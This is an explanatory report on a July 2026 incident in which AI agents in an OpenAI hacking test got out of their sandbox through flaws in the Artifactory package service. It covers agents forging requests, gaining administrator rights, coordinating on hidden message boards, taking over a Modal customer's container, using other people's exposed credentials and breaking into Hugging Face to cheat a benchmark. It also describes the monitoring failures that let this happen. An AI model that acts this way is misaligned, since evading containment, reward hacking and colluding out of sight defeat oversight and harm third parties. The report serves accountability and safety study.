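# The July 2026 OpenAI agent incident: escape from a cybersecurity test and the compromise of Hugging Face and a Modal Labs customer

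## What happened, who was involved and the terms needed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into another company. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July after a short pause, and by 8 July agents had reached the public internet through a flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages. On 9 July they ran their own commands in a container (a walled-off compartment on a shared computer) belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. From 11 to 13 July they broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models and datasets, and took access keys and private source code while looking for anything that would help them pass their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An alarm at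 OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to connect the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July. Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

About 1,200 AI agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An agent is one run of an AI model that has a task and some tools and acts over many steps, so one model can power thousands of agents at the same time. Early coverage wrongly described a single agent. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, from 22 July, said it had "freed itself from confinement". The mistake probably stuck because Hugging Face watched the attack from outside, where much of it came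 through one hijacked container. The number of agents matters for the largest question about the incident, whether it was a case of loss of control, meaning that AI systems act outside what their operators permit and the operators can't stop them promptly.

### The companies

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. It built the test environment, ran the test on its own machines and supplied the models that did the hacking.

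Agents in several of OpenAI's test runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold datasets and solutions for their own tasks. The site's servers open and process datasets that users upload, and the agents got in by uploading datasets built to exploit that process.

Modal Labs rents out computing power. One of its customers had put a copy of CyberGym, an older hacking benchmark, at a public web address with no login. The agents took full control of that customer's container and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code there and that Modal's own platform had not been compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). Modal has an interest in that account, but OpenAI's investigation came to the same conclusion.

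JFrog sells Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages. OpenAI hosted its own copy, separate from JFrog's cloud service, and the agents found flaws in it that JFrog did not know about. Security specialists call such flaws zero-days because the maker has had no days to fix them when someone first exploits them. JFrog says in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that it has since released a fix to all its customers.

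Agents also used one customer's account at a storage service, which OpenAI has not identified and calls Organization 1, to store files. They found the customer's credentials (any password, key or token that gives access to an account) in a public archive of pasted text.

### How a hacking test works

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, so that it can keep working, for hours if necessary. The model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it acts. A transcript is the full record of the reasoning, commands and outputs from one run.

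In a hacking test, such an agent attacks a target, a program with a security flaw. The target's machine holds a flag, a secret string that the agent cannot read without breaking in. The agent submits the flag as proof of the break-in, and an automated program called the scorer determines whether the agent has passed.

OpenAI was running a test of this type called ExploitGym. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents 898 tasks based on flaws that had affected real software: 520 from ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based web browsers, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. Most earlier benchmarks had asked models to reproduce or repair flaws. ExploitGym asks them to turn a flaw into a working attack, which is much harder because the attacker has to work out exactly where things sit in a computer's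 memory while a program runs. Defenders want to know which flaws an AI agent could exploit so they can patch those first, and AI companies want to know how dangerous a model would be if someone misused it.

University researchers designed the benchmark. Their co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the design, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments. In the published results, the best agent solved 157 of the 898 tasks, with two hours allowed for each.

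### One task from instruction to score

In an invented example of a task, a small program called *tagread* opens music files and prints each song's title. It sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the title but never checks whether the title fits.

The agent receives the program's source code, a compiled copy, a short description of the flaw and a sample music file whose 300-character title makes *tagread* crash. It does not receive the patch that later fixed the flaw. Its task is to turn the crash into an attack that runs code on the target and to bring back the flag. The target is a second copy of *tagread*, which runs in a separate container under an account with almost no rights. A helper program in that container can read out the flag, but only code already running inside *tagread* can start the helper.

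The agent first opens the sample file in its own copy of *tagread*, watches the program crash and works out that the surplus characters overwrite the part of memory that determines which code *tagread* runs after reading the title. It then builds a new music file whose extra characters direct the program to the helper. It may install a debugger or another tool along the way. Finally, it sends the file to the target, receives the flag and submits it.

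Wang and colleagues then apply two checks. The scorer compares the submitted string with the true flag, and then an AI judge reads the transcript to see whether the attack really used the flaw in the task. If our agent had instead exploited an easier bug in the way *tagread* handles the artist's name, it would have the right flag and still fail. This happens often. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the published experiments, and only 120 of them counted. The agents in OpenAI's own version of the test assumed that their route would be checked, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had left that check out, so a correct flag would have passed however the agent got it.

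If the spilled characters can crash *tagread* but can never reach the part of memory that controls it, no attack through this flaw exists and the task is impossible. Wang and colleagues warned that some of their tasks might be impossible, because they did not have a solution for every one. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. An agent stuck on an impossible task can give up or look for another way to get the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a good score in a way that the task's designers did not intend.

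### Why the safeguards were off and the package service was on

OpenAI's customers use its models behind classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs and block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI switched these off for the test. It said it wanted to measure the most a model can do, to decide what safeguards the model needs before release.

Published benchmark results support this reasoning. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped the agent before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got beyond scouting. A test under those conditions measures the filter and provides almost no information about the model. Wang and colleagues also disabled safeguards for their main experiments, under programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to approved security researchers, so OpenAI's decision to do the same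 was not unusual. But it left the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the agents ran, as the main barrier between the agents and other people's computers.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the sandbox as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing packages. This exception was deliberate, since agents doing this kind of work need compilers, debuggers and code libraries, and nobody can predict the full list in advance. Wang and colleagues had made a similar exception in their own set-up. They let agents download standard Linux and Python packages and the tools for building V8, but blocked every other outside address, partly to stop agents from searching the web for answers.

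OpenAI placed Artifactory between the agents' sandboxes and the internet. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory fetched it from a public registry, kept a copy and passed it on. This let agents install packages without connecting to the internet themselves, and it made installation more reliable. But Artifactory itself needed outside access, so any agent that could make it fetch something other than a package had a way out. Agents in separate sandboxes also used the same Artifactory, so each could find what others left there. They improvised a message board inside it to write to one another, which OpenAI had never approved.

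### A released model and a research prototype

Two OpenAI models powered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An unreleased one, here called the internal research model, carried out most of the attack, including the main chain of break-ins. METR calls it HPIM, for "highly persistent internal model". OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol and says its training was meant to improve persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. Only a small number of employees used it, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the model.

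GPT-5.6 Sol powered a smaller share of the activity. A released model normally reaches customers with several protections: the classifiers, a system prompt (standing instructions that steer the model's behaviour) and, in OpenAI's coding product Codex, an optional second model that reviews risky actions before they run. A research prototype is an experimental model that has not yet been prepared for public release.

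The distinction mattered less in this incident because GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the test without its classifiers and with its other safeguards reduced. Its part in the attack is therefore weak evidence about what customers would see, though it is decent evidence that the behaviour was not limited to one prototype.

### The records

Much of what is known about the incident comes from OpenAI, which holds the test environment's logs, the transcripts and the training data, and ran the later experiments on causes. OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. It also let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to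 OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that it considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

Hugging Face published two accounts that draw on its own evidence. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates from 16 July, before anyone at Hugging Face knew of OpenAI's part, so OpenAI cannot have shaped it. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, is fuller, but OpenAI contributed to it. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, largely by pulling logs from the hijacked container outside its network and matching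 them against its own records. This reconstruction is good evidence of what passed through that container, but weak evidence of anything that happened inside OpenAI.

Reporters mostly had to work from these statements. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) came out on 20 July, when the attacker was still unnamed. A week later, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared Hugging Face's 23 printed pages with the little OpenAI had disclosed by then. In September, a group of outside researchers added a source that neither company controls, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which draws on traces the agents had left in public places online.

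| Record | Who made it | What interest they had |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the test environment | OpenAI, with CrowdStrike validating key findings | OpenAI's own test caused the harm, and it has customers to keep |
| Logs of the intrusion | Hugging Face | A victim that must reassure its users, and a host of open models with a reason to praise their use in defence |
| Suppliers' statements | JFrog; Modal, through Reuters | Each wants to show that its product held up or that it fixed the fault fast |
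| Press reports | Axios, Scientific American, Forlini and others | Speed and a striking story, with heavy reliance on company statements |
| Agents' transcripts and messages | The agents produced them, OpenAI stored and supplied them, METR and Redwood Research analysed them | METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and OpenAI could redact |
| Review of training data | OpenAI | A training fault that it can repair is a welcome explanation |
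| Later tests of the models | OpenAI | It gains if its commercial products look safer than the test set-up |
| Traces left in public | Swarm traces | No stake in either company, though some authors work for groups concerned with AI risk |

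## Warning signs in OpenAI's logs, April to early July 2026

For eleven weeks before they reached the internet on 8 July, OpenAI's agents had been using Artifactory in ways the company never intended. OpenAI reconstructed this history from its logs after the attack, and outsiders have little to check it against. METR's inquiry covered events from 26 June onward, and METR saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July.

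### Stray files and a request for help

On 20 April an agent saved a file of its own to Artifactory, the earliest case OpenAI has found. OpenAI has not named anyone who noticed it at the time, and the date came out late. OpenAI first described the incident in detail in early August at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronology based on the video of that talk, starting on 7 May with a training run for an unreleased model.

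In a training run, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks, and the process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to documents on Google Drive. It couldn't open them because it had no internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI hadn't intended that. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents. This technique, called server-side request forgery, tricks a server into accessing an address that the attacker can't reach directly. The attempt failed, but in the process the agent happened to write a file to Artifactory.

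Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent in another sandbox might have a copy and left a note in Artifactory asking for an upload, though it doubted this would work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a line of its reasoning in which it considers leaving a note and adds "but likely no".

This was the first post on the message board. By 13 May, other agents probing Artifactory had found notes like it, and over time they added their own. They could do so without breaking anything, because the shared Artifactory credential OpenAI had given its agents for installing packages also let them write files. An alarm designed to catch intruders would probably not have gone off, since every post came from a user with a valid login.

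Also on 13 May, an agent searching for the same protein file reasoned that its exercise might have come from Hugging Face, and searched there with a stranger's Hugging Face token that was already publicly exposed. OpenAI had given the experiment internet access through WebCache, a service that fetches web content under central controls. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone saw this search happen either.

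### What a team saw in late May

On 26 May agents made Artifactory send requests to the outside world, after the same trick had failed on 8 May. They did this partly by using information from the message board, and so gained internet access that OpenAI had denied them. It isn't clear how far this access went at first. OpenAI's table of events lists the agents as reaching arbitrary outside addresses on 26 May, but it also lists the first request to an arbitrary address on 4 June.

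On the same evening, agents in an unrelated run went much further with Hugging Face accounts. They worked through WebCache and did not need Artifactory. They found six exposed user tokens and, at 20:04 UTC, saved a file to a repository linked to a user's account, the earliest file that OpenAI can confirm its agents wrote to an outside platform. Within an hour they had built a relay on Hugging Face's app-hosting service and sent a Google search through it. They then requested access to two restricted benchmark datasets and used a second person's account to set up another relay. OpenAI has found no evidence that any of this led to the July intrusion, but agents were already using other people's credentials and looking for restricted benchmark data at Hugging Face more than six weeks before they broke into its servers.

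Around this time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board. It also saw runs using the internet without permission, which alone meant the sandbox wasn't working. OpenAI mentions only one agent on the board, so the team may have seen very little there, though the board would also have had posts by others. OpenAI hasn't named the team or said whom it told.

The message board stayed up and the shared credential stayed in use, whatever the team did. According to Willison's chronology, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June. This model also had access to Artifactory, so it could use the messages earlier models had left there.

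### Administrator access and the alert of 27 June

The agents used Artifactory more ambitiously in June. On 12 June they made it send a request to one of its own internal services. On 17 June they exchanged the first confirmed two-way messages, on a second copy of Artifactory. By the morning of 26 June they were explicitly teaching one another how to forge requests. OpenAI doesn't identify anyone who saw these steps as they happened.

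That evening, agents taking the ExploitGym test found a privilege-escalation flaw in an old part of Artifactory's login system. It let an agent turn the ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reproduced a conference slide on which OpenAI showed the agent's reasoning: "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" Within half an hour, agents had created two administrator accounts of their own. Before midnight they had added a plug-in that let them run commands inside Artifactory, and they first used it on 29 June.

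METR asked for the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained this access. In it, the agent comes across a message board where agents with different tasks were trying to help one another. The agent also appears to discuss instructions from another agent, which it describes as coordinating. The transcript is the only evidence from before the rebuild that anyone outside OpenAI has read in full, and it fits OpenAI's account. A person who read it on 27 June could have learned about both the board and the stolen administrator rights.

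On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alarm after detecting a port sweep, in which someone tries many network entry points to find out which ones respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the run was using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a pivot for reaching other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

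OpenAI hasn't explained this advice. The most charitable guess is that scanning and break-ins looked normal because the agents were taking a hacking test. Somebody on call could easily make that mistake, but nothing in an ExploitGym task calls for a search of OpenAI's research network. The responders also seem to have missed the administrator-level compromise, which was the worst part. OpenAI reports that evidence of it turned up in the next investigation, on 5 July. If staff had stopped the run on 27 June, they would have stopped it before the agents first ran commands inside Artifactory and a week before the outage.

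### The outage, the repair and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents sent so much traffic through Artifactory that it stopped working. Responders trying to restore it on 5 July noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. This time they found the command-running plug-ins, changed settings, and an unauthorised user account and storage areas. They concluded that someone had taken over Artifactory at administrator level. OpenAI took it offline the same day, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

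OpenAI's repair of the known flaw was fast and fairly thorough. It had a rebuilt copy running less than six hours after the security incident opened. It removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the part of the login system that the agents had exploited, and restricted the kinds of request they could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt copy failed that day.

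OpenAI did much less about the agents' communication. It says that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know the board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant, and that the rebuild cleared the board only as a side effect. This account is hard to reconcile with some earlier coverage. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that OpenAI had discovered the messages in early July and then removed the agents' ability to post them. Willison's chronology also describes OpenAI deleting the messages after the outage.

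Both versions could be true if the staff doing the work knew about the messages and their leaders did not. Some staff certainly knew, because the responders of 27 June had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI's statement covers only leaders. If it is accurate, the information never reached the people who were deciding how serious the problem was. The old messages were probably also still available in the storage that OpenAI had preserved.

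Because OpenAI missed the message board, it treated the takeover as a fault in Artifactory that it could patch. But the internal research model had been in training while the board and the improvised internet access were available, and OpenAI's later review found that some kinds of unauthorised behaviour increased during that training. Wiping the board removed the messages but did not change the model. The agents also didn't need Artifactory to set up message boards. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up various kinds of unauthorised boards since at least May, and *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes another group of agents that used a public wiki in the same way.

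On 7 July OpenAI approved a restart. Researchers then launched several large ExploitGym experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC, and agents were on the public internet again at 00:06.

### What OpenAI could have known

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up OpenAI's technical report by saying that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In August, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *What Happened* that letting the models continue training after the July outage was an "utterly insane move". These judgements are fairer for some warning signs than for others.

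The events of April and early May are weak grounds for blame. A single unexpected file in a package store or a note asking for a missing database looks like clutter. They look ominous now because OpenAI reviewed its records already knowing about the attack. It says it tuned its searches of the models' past reasoning to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack, and nobody had such a search in May. The use of Hugging Face tokens was more serious because those accounts belonged to other people, but OpenAI does not indicate that any employee knew of it at the time.

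It is much harder to excuse the later failures as clear only in hindsight, because employees saw the signs at the time. By the end of May, a team had watched agents use the internet without permission. OpenAI should at least have closed the route and told whoever was responsible for the sandbox. On 27 June, responders knew that a run was moving through the network and that its agents were leaving messages for one another. Stopping one test run would have wasted some computing time and caused a delay, which is minor compared with the risk of letting it continue.

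The decision to restart on 7 July looks even worse, because OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken control of the one service connecting their sandboxes to the outside world. The test was meant to measure how well these models could break into software, and they had just broken into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could have expected at the time that they would attack the repaired copy too. It could also have partly foreseen the motive, since Wang and colleagues had warned that some ExploitGym tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had enough reason to keep the tests switched off, even though nobody could have predicted from this that the agents would break into Hugging Face in particular or that hundreds of them would take part.

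*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report from 29 September. According to the newspaper, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time, and the employees say that no new security measures followed. The reporters saw messages, so this is stronger than rumour, but the employees are anonymous. The opening describes a general worry about monitoring and doesn't mention Artifactory, but it suggests that the gap in monitoring was visible before the attack. OpenAI already ran automated monitors over the written reasoning of many models in training, and had not applied them to these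 tests.

OpenAI has conceded much of this in two documents published on the same day. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post, it wrote that they "should have", and it accepted that weaknesses in how it responded to early warning signs and passed them on had contributed to the incident. Both statements begin with "the benefit of hindsight", which is a fair qualification for the April file but too generous for the decision on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also plans to escalate warning signs that include unauthorised coordination between agents. The 27 June alarm was real, and the responders had found such coordination.

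Pausing the tests for a few more days probably would not have prevented the attack if OpenAI had then restarted with the same set-up, because the copy of Artifactory it switched back on was still connected to the internet and still had undiscovered flaws. After 20 July, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment altogether, which is the kind of step the evidence of 5 July had warranted.

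## How the agents reached the internet and used accounts on Modal and other services

The first outside page that agents reached after the restart was on the public bug tracker of Chromium, the browser project behind some of ExploitGym's tasks. By the evening of 9 July, agents could send requests to almost any address on the internet, had full control of a stranger's container on Modal and were storing files in another stranger's account. OpenAI gives these times for the main steps, all in UTC:

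| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | An agent reaches the Chromium bug tracker |
| 8 July, 16:01 | An agent writes to what becomes the new message board |
| 9 July, 03:32 | An agent posts instructions for breaking into an application on Modal |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code in that application's container |
| 9 July, 08:46 | Agents start relaying requests to arbitrary outside addresses through Artifactory |
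| 9 July, 11:34 | Agents have administrator rights in the Modal container, one command at a time |
| 9 July, 18:14 | Agents find a login for Organization 1 in a public archive |
| 9 July, 18:59 | Agents upload their first files to that account |
| 9 July, 20:16 | Two agents have a continuous session with administrator rights on Modal |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens |

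### Out through the package service

On 28 July OpenAI said that the test environment had not given the models "direct" internet access. This was true, but the agents reached the internet indirectly, through the package service Artifactory. They had returned to server-side request forgery, which had already worked in May. An agent sent Artifactory a request that looked like part of installing a package but pointed to another address, and Artifactory fetched whatever was there and returned it. A firewall around the sandbox can't stop this, because the agent contacts only the package service, which it is allowed to use.

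The agents did this on a large scale. METR examined a copy, made on 20 July, of the part of Artifactory's storage that held the main message board. It contained about 20 million files and directories, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent one another. METR estimates from a sample that over 90% of the rest related to cheating on hacking tasks, and that most of it came from agents trying to reach outside addresses. Less than 5% looked like ordinary software installation. These percentages are rough because an AI model picked the sample.

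Some agents also tried a more direct route. On 9 July, one gained root access (unrestricted administrator rights) on the virtual machine that housed its sandbox. A second agent independently did the same that night and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection even though the agent controlled the virtual machine, and it got out only by going back to Artifactory, which it could still reach because of the exception for packages.

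OpenAI first described this differently. On 21 July it said the models had moved through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. The technical report of 26 August mentions no such machine in its account of these days. The report is more detailed and gives times, so it is probably more reliable, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

Meanwhile, the agents replaced the message board that OpenAI had wiped. They wrote messages as the names of new directories, which they could create with the minimal rights needed to install packages. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01 on 8 July, whereas METR dates the first message on the main board to about 23:00. The two times are probably consistent, because METR also found that the agent that wrote that message had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create directories, and had made some as tests.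 Other agents were already using a smaller board elsewhere in Artifactory by 17:00. The board helped the agents escape because an agent that found a way out could explain it to the others.

### Which flaws, and what JFrog fixed

OpenAI's July statements described a single zero-day in Artifactory, while JFrog wrote of several. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* listed this mismatch among its open questions. OpenAI's technical report mostly answers it, since the agents exploited different flaws for different purposes:

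- the login flaw that had made them administrators in June;
- server-side request forgery, which got them onto the internet from 8 July;
- a flaw in how Artifactory stores container images (ready-made software environments), which they exploited from 9 July;
- a flaw in how it processes packages for the programming language Ruby, which let them run commands inside Artifactory on 13 July and steal the key it uses to sign administrators' login tokens.

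The July statements referred to the flaw that opened the way out.

Nobody has publicly matched that flaw to an entry in the official catalogues. One candidate is *CVE-2026-65925* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. It describes how a user with only read access could make Artifactory send requests to unintended addresses and return the responses. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65618* (2026) describes a similar weakness, which OpenAI researchers reported. Both are rated 6.5 out of 10, or medium severity, but these scores don't account for how a particular company deploys the software. OpenAI had made Artifactory the only permitted link between its hacking agents and the internet, so a medium-severity flaw could be enough to give them internet access.

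The way OpenAI configured its rebuilt copy of Artifactory may have made the flaws more dangerous. According to ToolsLib (2026), JFrog's release notes warn that several of the flaws could be combined into a critical attack when anonymous access is on, which lets people use Artifactory without logging in. This setting is off by default and not recommended for live systems, but OpenAI seems to have had it on. Its table of events lists agents querying Artifactory's login service anonymously on 8 July and obtaining anonymous access tokens valid for a year on 9 July, and METR quotes an agent that noticed it could browse "without auth". If this reading is right, OpenAI took away the agents' shared password on 6 July and then let them in without one, presumably because they still had to install packages. The repair did stop the agents when they tried to turn their anonymous tokens into administrator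 rights.

JFrog released its fixes in late July. Willison counted eight flaws that JFrog's release notes credited to OpenAI staff, and ToolsLib gives the same number. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* gives nine, with no list to explain the extra one. JFrog patched its cloud customers' copies itself, but customers who ran their own, as OpenAI did, had to install the update.

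In August JFrog added that OpenAI had been running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event, but it didn't say which event it meant. If it meant the outage of early July, the agents got through the fully patched system on 8 July, and "fully patched" can only mean patched against known flaws. If it meant the alarm of 19 July, the patches arrived at about the time OpenAI was cutting its test environment off from Artifactory altogether. Fast patching is good for JFrog's other customers, but it did not prevent this escape.

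JFrog also put the computing behind the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, or about 340 AI processors running for a year. Few criminals could use that much computing to look for a way through a package store. Now that the flaws are public, they don't need to, so customers with old versions had to update quickly.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warns of another Artifactory flaw, which attackers were exploiting by September. It affected versions up to and including the July release that had fixed the flaws OpenAI reported. It has no known connection to OpenAI's agents.

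### The application on Modal

CyberGym, the older hacking test, comes from the same group at the University of California, Berkeley, as ExploitGym, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It has 1,507 tasks built on past flaws in 188 software projects, according to Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, and METR notes that many of them overlap with ExploitGym's. Modal's customer was running an application that accepted CyberGym submissions without a login and executed them. Because such an application runs other people's code, its operator needs to control who can send code and what the code can access.

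The agents exploited a weakness in the application to get root access inside the container, which was more access than the application offered to the public. At first they could run only one command per submission. By the evening of 9 July, two agents had a continuous session and could work freely in the container.

The agents may have got into the container some hours earlier than OpenAI's table suggests. *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark* (Crosley, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction puts the first session with root access at 04:01, whereas OpenAI lists the first code running there at 08:30. Hugging Face's time is more believable because Hugging Face recovered logs from the container itself. It also fits better with the message board, where an agent posted what OpenAI calls a "full exploitation recipe" at 03:32, probably after testing it.

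The agents already had internet access through Artifactory, but OpenAI told METR that Artifactory could make only limited kinds of request. From the container, agents could run whole scripts, log in to other services and get full responses. Hugging Face had also been blocking some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Requests sent through Modal weren't blocked for this reason.

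noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives Hugging Face's count of the agents' actions for each day, and 3,779 of about 17,600 fall on 9 July. So more than a fifth of the recorded campaign took place two days before any agent got into Hugging Face's servers. The agents spent much of that day building up their base. They used it to query other services with logins they had found, to forward traffic through short-lived tunnels and to pass results to other agents. METR also mentions that the container gave access to email credentials. One agent thought of writing to the owner of a restricted dataset, and according to METR ethical constraints stopped the agents from going ahead.

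### Why "Modal was hacked" is wrong

Bubna told Reuters that neither Modal's platform nor its isolation was compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). The platform is the system Modal runs for all its customers, and isolation is the barrier that separates each customer's container from the host machine and from other customers' containers. An intruder with root access inside one container can reach everything in that container, but nothing outside it without also breaking through the barrier.

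OpenAI says the agents' activity on Modal took place inside the customer's own container. Bubna told Axios that the agents exploited a vulnerability in the customer's code. The Axios article, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), nevertheless calls Modal the second company that OpenAI's agents hacked. Fortune (2026) was more careful and called Modal the second company affected. On Bubna's account, the agents hacked Modal's customer, and Modal's protections for its other customers may have been sound.

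Modal's version of events is probably right, though the evidence for it is decent but not independent. OpenAI supports its finding by quoting Modal's assurance, METR did not examine Modal's systems, and Modal has not published its logs. The agents were also capable of breaking out of containers, as they did at OpenAI and Hugging Face. But they already had what they needed from the Modal container, and no other Modal customer has reported an intrusion.

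Less is known about the customer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) relied on an unnamed source for the link to CyberGym, and Modal declined to comment on it. OpenAI's technical report later confirmed that the application was CyberGym but did not say who ran it. Anyone can download and set up CyberGym, so the application's name is not evidence that the Berkeley researchers had left it open.

### Organization 1 and the public web tools

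Organization 1 hosts software packages and container images for its users. The agents began uploading files to one user's account 45 minutes after they found its login. Until 13 July they used the account to store attack code, responses from other services and more credentials, including some from Hugging Face. At least some of these files were publicly accessible. One agent powered by GPT-5.6 Sol also added a new label to an image in an existing repository. OpenAI has found no sign of harm to Organization 1 beyond this account.

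Agents also used the account to attack OpenAI itself. Beginning on 9 July, they published their own container image there and got OpenAI's Artifactory to store it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. One agent hoped that the machine it was supposed to break into would start from the fake image, giving the agent control of it from the start. The swap in Artifactory succeeded, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ever loaded the fake image.

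The agents also used public web tools for pasting text, recording incoming requests, and taking screenshots of web pages. They combined these in unusual ways. In one case they packed a small web page into a very long URL and had a screenshot service open it. The service's browser ran the code in the page, which fetched data from elsewhere and displayed it, and the agents read the data from the screenshot. OpenAI says the agents did not compromise these services' platforms or any accounts on them, and its description contains no evidence that they did.

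### The four accounts

In its update of 28 July, OpenAI said its models had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident. The agents used one account as a relay and staging path and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

The data store is almost certainly the Organization 1 account, which OpenAI later described in nearly the same terms. The relay is very probably the customer's container on Modal, but this is an inference, because OpenAI never mentions the four accounts in its technical report. It does call the container an "outbound relay" there, the phrase it had used in July. When Axios asked about Modal on 28 July, OpenAI referred it to the update that lists the four accounts. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, also counts the Modal customer among the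 four, but it was summarising OpenAI's disclosures and may have made the same inference.

OpenAI said the agents had entered the accounts with exposed credentials, but the application on Modal needed no login. OpenAI may have counted as a credential the CyberGym access key that came with the recipe posted on 9 July. Or it may have worded its statement imprecisely in July, when its investigation was a week old.

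OpenAI has never identified the two accounts that agents only read. METR left some search terms out of its report because publishing them would have identified outside services not yet publicly linked to the incident.

The number four also leaves out 14 Hugging Face users, because it covers only other services. An agent found these users' tokens in a public dataset on 10 July, checked that they allowed it to write to the site, and posted them on the message board, which let the other agents start uploading files the next day. The number also excludes "a few accounts" that OpenAI said its models had entered during other tests.

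### Gaps in the logs

OpenAI's logs are most useful for showing what left its own systems. Much less evidence is available from the systems the agents reached. Hugging Face recovered only "some of the agent logs" from the Modal container, in the words Schneier quotes, and neither the customer nor Organization 1 has published any logs. If an agent copied something unrelated to its test from the container, the public record might not show it.

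The times are also uncertain. The transcripts METR received gave approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. METR had to reconstruct the action times and could check its method against only 20 exact times from OpenAI. Differences of minutes between accounts therefore mean little, but the accounts differ by more than four hours on the Modal container, which is too much to explain this way.

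The agents could also have altered the evidence. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the storage that METR studied, they had regained administrator rights over Artifactory. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages. It thinks it unlikely that they changed much, but it had no transcripts from 19 July and couldn't rule that out.

The escape came about 35 hours after the failed attempts of 6 July, when an agent's request went through. OpenAI has not published that agent's reasoning, or said whether the agent found the flaw by itself or already had information about where to look.

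## What the agents did inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

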